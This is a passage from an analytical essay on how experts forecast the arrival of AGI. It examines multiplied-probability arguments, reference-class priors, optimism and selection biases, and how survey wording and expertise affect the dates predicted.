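Only three of these steps (algorithms, fast learning and robots) are open problems in the sense of a missing ability or method, and their combined probability is about 14%. The other seven, which concern cost, factories, politics and bad luck, reduce that to 0.4%. Much of the extreme result therefore comes from including price and scale in the definition of AGI. A forecaster could accept the estimates for the technical problems and still give AGI a far higher chance under a definition without those requirements.

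### The multiple-stage objection

If ten steps each have an 80% chance, multiplying those chances gives 11%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this way of arguing the multiple-stage fallacy, because splitting an event into enough stages can make it look improbable, even one that later happens.

The multiplication itself is sound. For four steps A, B, C and D, it is always true that

$$P(A, B, C, D) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B) \times P(D \mid A, B, C)$$

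where the bar means "given that". The mistake is to put in the chance of each step as it looks today, instead of its chance in a world where the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an example themselves. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%, by giving him a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who has survived five is probably stronger than anyone thought, and his chance in the sixth is better than a coin flip.

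In the four-problem example, each problem alone has an 86% chance of being solved before 2043. If the problems are independent and teams work on them in parallel, the chance of solving all four is the product of their probabilities, 56%. If one advance would solve them all, the chance is 86%, and multiplying gives a figure 30 points too low. If the problems must be solved one after another, the chance is 14%, and multiplying gives a figure much too high. Multiplying the probabilities of linked steps can therefore make a forecast too low or too high, although people usually raise this objection against low forecasts.

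A list of steps can also leave out other routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare technology to a foggy forest with boulders across many of its paths. An expert who has seen every known path blocked can't conclude that there is no way through, because one open path is enough. They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover many paths, and that they commit strongly to only one technical assumption, that AGI will run on semiconductor chips. They also say their figures take account of earlier steps. For example, in a world on course for AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster than now, but they also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war. Finally, they cite the 41% for 2100 as proof that the method can produce high numbers.

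The 2100 figure is a weak defence, because nobody doubted that high inputs give a high output. It doesn't show that the 2043 inputs are right, and the 70% for avoiding war looks low. That estimate depends heavily on the possibility that China invades Taiwan and cuts off the supply of advanced chips. But it also assumes that the world has already massively expanded chip production, in which case Taiwan may matter less. The list also includes five events that could delay AGI and none that could bring it forward. When a critic raised this, Sanders agreed that including such events would give much higher numbers.

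These corrections could raise the 0.4% estimate many times over and still leave it low. Doubling the chance of each of the first five steps, up to a maximum of 100%, and ruling out any deliberate slowdown by people or AI gives about 14%. AGI before 2043 may well be unlikely under such a strict definition, even if 0.4% is much too low.

### Steady work and new ideas

Whether an expert can predict when an open problem will be solved depends partly on the kind of problem. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish "grind", which takes a lot of money and effort, from "insight", which takes an idea nobody has had. People are fairly good at estimating how long grind will take. For example, video games often come out late, but their announced release dates are rarely absurd, even though making a game involves a lot of creative work.

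New ideas are harder to predict than steady work, where a specialist can at least see how much is left to do. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has been open since 1859, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove it. They know more about it than anyone else, but they mainly know which approaches have failed. That doesn't tell them how many approaches remain or whether the next one will work. Even if a specialist knew that the wait for a solution was exponentially distributed with an average of 8 years, they could say only that there is an 80% chance it will come between 10 months and 18 years from now.

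Predicting when AGI will arrive is even harder than predicting when the Riemann hypothesis will be solved because, as Armstrong and Sotala point out, the hypothesis has an exact statement, while nobody knows exactly which ideas AGI requires.

Experts disagree about which problems need only steady work. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) say in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the remaining problems mostly need "business-as-usual research and engineering". Khoja gives AI a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, of scoring at least 95 on a scale he helped design to measure progress toward AGI. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that AI's algorithms lacked something fundamental, and they couldn't tell whether it was one thing or several. Models improved a great deal between the two essays, which may explain part of the difference. But an early date depends heavily on the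 judgement that a problem needs only engineering, which is hard to check until someone has solved the problem.

Some forecasters have avoided the question by dating AGI from the growth of computing power. In 1988, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used estimates of the brain's processing speed to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he changed the year to 2040. Armstrong and Sotala say that such an argument works only if the forecaster has first shown that AGI needs no new ideas, and that many forecasters skip that step.

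Driverless cars show that experts can misjudge engineering as well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when the cars would arrive, and by their count 27 had proved too early. Many came from heads of companies that were building the cars and had a commercial reason to name early dates. Armstrong and Sotala say project managers estimate well as long as they aren't directly involved in the project, and these executives were. Still, how well a car drove most of the time turned out to be a poor guide to how long it would take to handle rare, strange situations.

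### Looking for evidence

The obvious way to estimate an average waiting time is to look at past problems in AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders examine four: walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm. The worm, *C. elegans*, has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. Leaders of a project to simulate it expected success by 2014, or 2020 at the latest, but in 2023 the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat.

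All four were on the list because they remained unsolved. Elsewhere, the authors praise AI's rapid success at the board game Go and at parts of protein-structure prediction, but the comparison leaves out those waits. This is like estimating the average hospital stay from the patients still in their beds. The comparison also depends on what counts as solved. One author regularly took driverless taxis in 2023, while the essay counted driving as unsolved because the cars weren't yet as good or as cheap as human drivers.

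A fairer method keeps both solved and unsolved problems in the sample. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* did this with conjectures found on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020. The times taken to resolve them closely fitted an exponential curve, with half the conjectures still open after about 100 years. This gives some support to the shape of the curve in the four-problem example, but not to its 8-year average. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort the result. One likely bias is that conjectures become famous partly because they remain unproved for a long time.

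Even a fair sample would have to be large to give a precise date. If five comparable AI problems had taken 8 years on average, the true average could easily be anywhere from 5 to 16 years. If the four problems were worked on in parallel, that range alone would put the median date for solving all of them anywhere from 2036 to 2056.

History can also suggest how problems depend on each other, but the examples differ. Some problems have to be solved in order, as when Karpathy's early web-browsing agents had to wait for language models. One advance can also help with several problems, as when language models improved translation, summarising and programming together. Other problems can be bypassed. By 2023 Boston Dynamics had robots running obstacle courses with hand-designed control methods, which avoided the problem of getting a neural network to learn to walk, though this took about thirty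 years of engineering.

A forecaster's list of unsolved problems may also be incomplete. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists at reading medical scans within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Seven years later, US regulators had approved about 200 algorithms, but there was a shortage of radiologists. Kevin Fischer, who received one of the first approvals, explained that radiologists can recognise a rare condition after seeing it once, and that much of their job is discussing findings with other doctors. Hospitals also restrict access to their data, and a system that works in one hospital may fail in another. Most of these obstacles came from radiology and hospitals rather than from neural networks, Hinton's field.

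Past waiting times may now be least useful for estimating the speed of research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that AI models, with varying degrees of independence, had solved over half of First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By August, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI had announced ten more mathematical advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. A 100-year half-life measured up to 2020 may be badly out of date for problems like these. It is less clear that AI will speed up work on its own missing abilities as much, because mathematical problems are stated exactly and others can check the proofs.

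METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, concerns AI development directly. If that speed-up applied to all four problems, worked on in parallel, the median would fall between 2031 and 2038. But if the forecaster based her 8-year average on recent progress, which AI had already accelerated, applying METR's figure would count the same speed-up twice.

She could also give up on the list and treat each year as one more attempt at building AGI, with an unknown chance of success. In the version that Epoch AI describes, the forecaster chooses a probability for the first year of AI research and decides how quickly to lower it as the years pass without success. Suppose she starts at 1 in 100 and uses the simplest rule for lowering it. After 70 failed years, the chance for the next year is

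$$\frac{1}{100 + 70} \approx 0.6\%$$

This calculation doesn't include any open problems, so a specialist's knowledge of them has no effect on it. The result depends heavily on the choice of 1 in 100 and the choice to count years. Tom Davidson's longer version for Open Philanthropy also counts researchers and computing power, so a year with far more of both can count as many attempts instead of one.

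## What optimism and pessimism would explain

A forecaster who counts years instead of open problems takes her date from a general view of how long hard inventions take. According to the rival explanation, most forecasters do something like this without noticing, and the technical problems they mention have little effect on their dates. The explanation has four premises:

1. Researchers who give very different dates know about roughly the same open problems.
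2. That knowledge leaves room for dates decades apart.
3. Each researcher picks a date within that room by leaning early or late.
4. The leanings differ enough to account for most of the disagreement.

Forecasts do leave room for optimism and pessimism, since a single list of four problems gave dates from 2032 to 2056. People with the same knowledge also commonly disagree. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. The last premise is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe a forecaster's optimism or pessimism separately from the dates it is supposed to explain.

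### Four meanings of optimism

"Optimism" is often meant as a description rather than a criticism, and it can refer to how soon AI will advance or to how well it will turn out. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey of machine-learning researchers from late 2019, uses the word in both senses in consecutive sentences. It calls the researchers optimistic about progress because they had moved some near-term forecasts earlier, and optimistic about how human-level AI would affect society. They gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, which isn't especially soon, and expected it to go well, whereas Kokotajlo expects it soon and dreads it.

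A forecaster's optimism or pessimism is a bias when it comes from something that has no bearing on when AGI will arrive, such as a salary or a hope. Expecting AGI soon, or expecting it to go well, is reasonable if the evidence supports it.

"Optimism" and "pessimism" can also describe reasonable priors. A prior is the probability a person starts with before looking at the details of a case, and one sensible way to choose it is to use a reference class, a group of similar past cases. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put AI in a class with computer hardware, which has improved exponentially, and got early dates. Someone who puts it with driverless cars and fusion power will get late ones, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

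Even forecasters who agree on the reference class can end up decades apart. If nothing marks 2026 as early or late in the search for AGI, there is an even chance that the search is more than half over, so the median remaining wait equals the time already spent. A forecaster who starts the clock in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop where AI got its name, counts 70 years so far and gets a median arrival date of 2096. Another who starts it in 2012, when neural networks began to outperform other methods at recognising images, gets 2040.

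Shared evidence won't necessarily bring them together. By the same reasoning, after $t$ years of searching, the chance of success within the next $n$ years is

$$\frac{n}{t+n}$$

The chance of AGI by 2040 is therefore 14/84, or about 17%, for the forecaster who counts from 1956 and 50% for the one who counts from 2012. If both then learn of a breakthrough that is three times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2040 as in one where it doesn't, each should triple the odds. That raises the first forecaster's estimate to 37.5% and the second's to 75%. Both updates are correct, but the gap between the estimates has grown from about 33 percentage points to 37.5.

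Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing arguments from past patterns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still hold. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, did well on this test because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson's forecast of another technological revolution, based on the timing of earlier ones, did worse because it conflicted with many plausible views about how history works. The test may expose a weak pattern, but it doesn't determine whether to count from 1956 or 2012. A forecaster can therefore try several starting points and keep the one that gives the date she wanted, which makes the prior unreasonable.

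### Working on AGI

Most experts would lose a strong bias if they quickly learned of their mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala draw on psychological research which found that experts judge well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts AGI may go a whole career without learning whether the forecast was right. Any AGI forecasters who are biased have therefore had little chance to find out, though this doesn't show that they are biased.

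One likely bias is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. In experiments published in 1994, which Armstrong and Sotala cite, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found that people underestimated how long they would take to finish tasks, but not how long others would take. The fallacy should bias researchers who are trying to build AGI toward early dates, and have much less effect on those who work on something else. But finishing a personal task is very different from thousands of people working for decades on a machine nobody has built, so the size of the effect on AGI forecasts is a guess.

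AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's forecast date as depending on both their knowledge of AI and a general outlook unrelated to that knowledge. People whose outlook favours early dates are more likely to go into AI and, within AI, to work on AGI. The experts' dates will then be earlier than those of randomly chosen people with the same knowledge.

This can happen even if everyone has reasonable priors and reasons well. Imagine 1,000 well-informed people whose forecasts for AGI average 2060, and suppose that the 50 who go to work on AGI have an average of 2035. A survey of only those 50 would give a date 25 years earlier than the average for the whole group. The other 950 would average 2061, little more than a year later than the whole group. This is why AI Impacts expects the specialists' forecasts to be distorted most. It estimates the bias at no more than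 about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several decades more between AI researchers and everyone else.

These figures are upper limits because each is the whole gap between the groups' forecasts, and knowledge could explain part of that gap. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considers the possibility that human-level AI really is near and that the people working on it are the first to see it. She finds it hard to imagine that selection plays no part, but she can't tell how large a part it plays.

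Grace hoped that the shape of the forecasts would help tell these explanations apart. The planning fallacy might shrink every wait by the same fraction, selection would give extra weight to the early part of the AI researchers' range, and knowledge might narrow the range or rule out some dates. But all three would look much alike on a graph, and all roughly fit the forecasts. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) found that people at a conference on human-level AI expected most milestones in roughly half the time that people at two general AI conferences did. The first group's ranges were also narrower, by about the same proportion as their waits. Halving every wait would automatically narrow the ranges this much, so the narrower ranges don't necessarily reflect better knowledge.

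### Something to gain

Heads of AI companies have a reason to forecast early dates for AGI, because early dates appeal to the investors they need. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes this point in its review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, but it adds that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic. It guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years.

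Forecasting a late date can also serve the forecaster's interests. A critic who has argued for years that deep learning will fall short has a reputation to protect, and rival methods attract more money if people believe that deep learning has stopped progressing. But having an interest in a forecast doesn't make it insincere. Marcus's offer of a bet suggests that he believes what he says.

A prize for accuracy can cause trouble of its own. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study events that could happen at any time, where forecasters receive their reward as soon as the event occurs. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AGI arrives in 2035, a 30% chance that it arrives in 2050, and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. Her honest probability for AGI by 2050 is 50%. But if AGI arrives in 2035 she collects her reward 15 years sooner, and she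 values an early reward twice as much as a late one. The answer that gives her the best expected Brier score, weighted in this way, is

$$\frac{p + er}{1 + er} = \frac{0.5 + 0.2 \times 1}{1 + 0.2 \times 1} \approx 58\%$$

where $p$ is what she believes, $e$ is the chance of an early arrival and $r$ is the extra value of an early reward (here 100%). When the question asks for a date instead, the same incentive shifts her whole forecast earlier.

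Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of this behaviour in tournament data from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The incentive can reverse for events that could be ruled out early, such as a player winning a series she might lose in the second match. Nothing is likely to rule out AGI early, so here the incentive favours early dates. It shouldn't affect the AI Impacts surveys, which don't pay for accuracy.

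Early dates are also more likely to be recorded. AI Impacts (2015) imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a collector of predictions will find only the early dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements with surveys of similar people and reports that the survey dates are later by roughly a decade, though only about half of the surveys showed the difference.

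### The crowd and the lifespan

Forecasters also react to one another's predictions. Some move toward the consensus, despite their own information, to avoid having the worst forecast, while others exaggerate to stand out. Conformity would favour early dates at a company where everyone talks about 2028 and late dates in a university department where talk of AGI sounds naive. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who share networks and incentives can make the same errors, in which case fifty matching forecasts may provide little more information than one.

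People may even conform to an opinion that their colleagues don't hold. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey about computers that have experiences of their own, in which participants also guessed their own group's median answer. Experts in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%. Self-selection may explain part of the gap, if the people who took the survey were more convinced than the colleagues they had in mind.

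The last proposed bias is the wish to see AGI in one's lifetime, perhaps in the hope that it will prevent one's death. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict that a favourable technology will arrive at the latest date still within their lifetimes. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and compared them with the year each predictor would turn seventy. AI Impacts reports that she saw a strong match, but it heard this third-hand, through Brooks and then Kelly. If the law held for AGI, older forecasters would give earlier dates than younger ones.

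### Ninety-five old predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tested this idea in 2012 on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected them from the literature, and 95 of them included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the year the predictor gave a 50% chance, the middle of a range, or the median estimate of a group of experts. If someone had given a date only for a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which can mean either a range or an end date.

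Of the 55 predictions for which the predictor's lifespan could be estimated, only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around that death, about 17% would have fallen in the same ten-year window, so there is little left for the law to explain.

However, someone who hopes to see AGI could predict any date within their lifetime, not just one near its end. A better test is whether older people predict shorter waits, as they should if they are fitting AGI into the years they have left. In AI Impacts' edited version of the collection, the correlation between age and predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017). AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

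Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts (39%). A cynic would say researchers favor such dates because they are near enough to make their work matter but too distant to be proved wrong during their careers. But most of the predictions fell outside this range, and an honest forecaster can also predict the same wait for decades, as in the example of the 20-sided die.

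They saw the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, mostly from before the slump in AI funding in the 1980s and 1990s, and suspected that newer predictions contained the same errors. But the sample is small, and it excludes predictions with distant dates because those can't have failed yet.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) is best known for finding that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that this finding rests on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The public data doesn't record whether a predictor was an expert, only how the person reached the prediction. One label, "expert authority", covers both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The 62 predictions with that label were treated as the experts' predictions, and the other 33 as the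 non-experts'. As a result, five people, including Kurzweil and Brooks, appear in both groups, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert.

So the paper in effect compared predictions that rested on authority with predictions that rested on something else. Grace thinks the categories are too muddled to support much of a conclusion, though the similarity between the two groups might suggest that giving reasons doesn't affect the predicted date.

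AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and some other unsuitable entries, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. It then sorted the predictors again by what they worked on. The counts and median years below are its figures for predictions made since 2000. The last two columns come from Armstrong's recount after Grace found the error.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
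|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though the samples are tiny. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others", but this window is wider than his original one, so it is bound to include more predictions. Researchers who work directly on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, which fits poorly with the argument that knowing the open problems makes people give later dates. Selection would produce this order if people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, but so would knowledge if AGI really were near.

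The original finding has persisted despite its correction. Ten years after Grace's post, Sarma and colleagues repeated that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts, in a report that language models mostly drafted and people checked.

### Telling the explanations apart

Better data could separate the explanations, because each makes different predictions about other features of a forecast. The table lists a biased leaning and a reasonable prior separately because a reasonable prior would pass some of the same tests as knowledge.

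| Test | If dates carry knowledge | If they come from a biased leaning | If they come from a reasonable prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people who know the open problems better give different dates? | Yes | Only if the bias comes with the job | Not because of that knowledge |
| Does the date stay the same when the question is reworded? | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Does the date depend on specific problems? | Yes | No, though the forecaster may name some afterwards | No |
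| Is the forecaster more accurate than others? | Yes | Only by luck | Yes, if the past cases really are similar |
| Does the date move when someone solves a named problem? | Yes, by about as much as the forecaster said that problem added | Hardly, because another problem takes its place | Somewhat, as it would for any sign of progress |

A difference between experts and other people is weak evidence, because selection into the field would also produce one. Following the same people before and after they learned about an open problem would be more informative. If rewording the question moves a person's date by decades, the date can't have come from firm knowledge or from a settled prior. A date that stays the same proves much less, since a committed optimist will give an early date however the question is worded.

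A forecaster who always predicts late dates will seem knowledgeable whenever progress is slow, so accuracy can mislead. To rule that out, the forecasts have to cover some developments that arrived sooner than most people expected and some that arrived later. Even then, a good record might come from knowing how long such developments usually take rather than from understanding the unsolved problems.

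A solved problem gives the clearest test, but only if the forecaster has said in advance how much that problem matters. In the four-problem example, solving one brings the median forward by about eight years if researchers have to take the problems in order, but by only two if separate teams are working on all four at once. A forecaster who barely changed their estimate could therefore be either stubborn or right. Karpathy, for instance, would have to say now how many of the ten years in his forecast are due to continual learning.

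## What surveys show about wording and expertise

Survey answers alone are enough to check whether forecast dates stay the same when the question is reworded and whether people who know more give different dates, which are two of these tests. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of its questions, so the groups should be about equally knowledgeable, and any large gap between their dates comes from the wording.

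### Asking for a year or a probability

In 2023, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability of HLMI (the fixed-probabilities format) put a 50% chance 17 years away. Those who were asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years (the fixed-years format) put it 34 years away. Both formats ask for points on the same curve of probability over time, so the answers should match. Anyone who expects a 50% chance within 17 years has to give more than 50% for 20 years, but the fixed-years group's combined forecast was still below 50% at 30 years.

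Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that format affected the answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 survey. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, the fixed-probabilities format made the predicted wait for human-level AI 57% shorter. Psychologists had seen such differences before but offered no clear guidance on which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts combines the answers from both. Its published date of 2047 falls between about 2040 from one format and about 2057 from the other.

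Such a large effect suggests that many respondents were working out an answer on the spot. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

Still, the answers weren't arbitrary. Even the fixed-years format in 2023 gave a forecast of 34 years, shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and apparently influenced respondents' answers. The format also can't explain why people who saw the same version gave such different dates.

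### Every task or every job

The change from tasks to occupations has a much larger effect. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour. These are the median years from all four AI Impacts surveys:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
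| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both the order of the forecasts and the size of the gap between them are odd. If an occupation is a set of tasks, full automation should become possible no later than HLMI, but respondents put it decades later every time.

This gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs is hard to explain if forecasters date AGI from a list of open problems. If machines need better memory and dexterity to do every task, they need the same things to do every job. The list would have to include another problem that holds up jobs but not tasks. On the 2023 figures, that problem would take another 69 years to solve after researchers had solved all the others in 24.

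The inconsistencies in the answers about AI research are especially troubling because this is the job the respondents know best. In 2016 the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task within 45 years. Respondents who were asked about occupations put the automation of AI research alone much further off, at 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. Those who had studied in Asia even put it five years later than the automation of all jobs, which includes AI research.

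The best defence of these answers is that people thought the two questions described different milestones. A job involves keeping a project going for months, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes, and respondents may not have thought of these as tasks. The surrounding questions also differed. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

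This probably explains part of the gap, but it doesn't support the idea that the HLMI dates reflect the open problems. If picturing the hardest job adds decades to a forecast, then people who were asked about tasks gave little weight to the hardest cases, where the open problems matter most.

AI Impacts also derived a date in a third way, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they started working in it. Someone who had worked for six years and thought the area had come a quarter of the way would need another 18 years at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, close to the direct HLMI forecast and far from the 93 years for full automation. But a researcher's own area could reach human level long before the most difficult one does, so this is only weak support for the earlier date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey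 forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which avoids choosing between them but doesn't resolve the conflict.

### Contradictions within one group

AI Impacts compared answers from different people, while a survey after the XPT asked the same participants several versions of a question. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar describes their answers as apparently inconsistent.

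Two of the survey's questions were about a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The median AI specialist gave this a 15% chance by 2070 when it was labelled "transformative AI", but a 5% chance by 2100 when the question was simply about economic growth. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Both medians come from 23 people, and if they were the same 23, at least some of them contradicted themselves.

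Superforecasters were less inconsistent on the same pair of questions, giving 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. On AGI itself, about 26% of them gave at least an even chance that it would arise by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among all the experts, the shares were 36% and 61%.

Some differences of this kind can be reasonable. The median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" by 2060 but gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. Advanced AI had to pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person, and learning the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. AGI had to substitute fully for human labour or transform the world as profoundly as that would. Someone could reasonably expect advanced AI to arrive decades before AGI.

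### A share of votes reported as a probability

The wording of the LEAP survey confused some of the people who answered it and the people who reported it. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then forecast what share of the panel would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The 23% for "rapid" was a forecast share of votes, but Murphy and colleagues first reported it as a probability.

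The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two quantities can be. To adapt the example, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 36\%$$

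Now suppose that another expert has the same opinion of the panel and answers 23%. The chance $p$ that he gives to rapid progress comes from

$$0.9p + 0.2(1 - p) = 0.23, \qquad p \approx 4\%$$

An answer of 23% could therefore come from an expert who thinks rapid progress is very unlikely. The answer is certain to equal the expert's own probability only if the expert trusts every panelist to choose correctly.

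Some panelists didn't answer the question as written. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what panelists were being asked. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it. The 23% is probably a mixture of vote shares and probabilities, and nobody can now separate the two.

Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count votes and reward accurate forecasts of them. He also pointed out that the report's five main findings rest on many other results. titotal accepts both points but would also have asked for each expert's own probability. Including that question would have been better, because an expert's forecast of other people's votes reveals little about whether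 the expert's own view depends on open problems.

Bouchard had already objected to the scenarios in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Even in the "slow" scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some modern homes. A panelist who expected almost no progress still had to choose "slow". Bouchard worried that this description would act as an anchor, pulling panelists toward predicting more progress than they otherwise would.

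Another of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. He and those people disagree about what AI could do in 2025, before anyone has estimated how long an open problem will take. Some disagreement over AGI dates may therefore come from different beliefs about existing systems, which people can test, rather than from optimism or a deeper understanding of what is missing.

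### Citations, seniority and favoured methods

It is harder to test whether knowledge changes the date people forecast for AGI, because researchers have to measure knowledge indirectly, using things such as citations and job titles. The old claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions can't be used as evidence, since Grace traced it to a spreadsheet error.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. It also used the term HLMI, but set a lower bar than AI Impacts did, defining it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year was 2040 among 72 respondents from two conferences on AGI. It was 2050 among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and also among 26 members of the Greek AI association. It was 2048 among 43 respondents from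 a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, whose participants were often critical of claims that progress would be easy.

The ten-year gap between AGI enthusiasts and highly cited researchers would fit either explanation, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to attend a conference about it. The order also reverses in the mean years, which were 2073 for the enthusiasts and 2072 for the researchers. Means are a poor guide here because the form accepted any year up to 5000, so a few distant answers can move the average a long way. But ten years is still a small difference compared with the variation within each group.

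Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to see whether people's technical views predicted their dates. About 48% chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks and 35% systems with bodies. Nearly a third chose methods that were "currently completely unknown". The choices had no relevant correlation with the dates. This somewhat weakens the argument that later dates come from technical understanding, since someone who thinks AGI needs an undiscovered method should expect it to take longer. However, respondents could choose several approaches, and they may not have thought AGI required every approach they chose.

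Some strong sceptics were also missing. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for answers, to see whether they held different views, but only three replied.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a regression on the 2016 AI Impacts survey that separates the effects of citations, seniority, gender, region and question format. Neither citations nor seniority predicted the HLMI date. By the best estimate, the expected wait was about 10% shorter for researchers one standard deviation above average in citations and 10% longer for those one standard deviation above average in seniority, but both differences could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 30% shorter to 17% longer for citations, and from 15% shorter to 42% longer for seniority.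 These intervals rule out a very large effect of citations, but senior researchers could still expect a noticeably longer wait.

*Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed the 2016 respondents in 2019 and matched 49 people's answers across the two surveys. Their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. This shift fits the argument for late dates if experience teaches researchers how hard the problems are, but it wasn't statistically significant in such a small sample.

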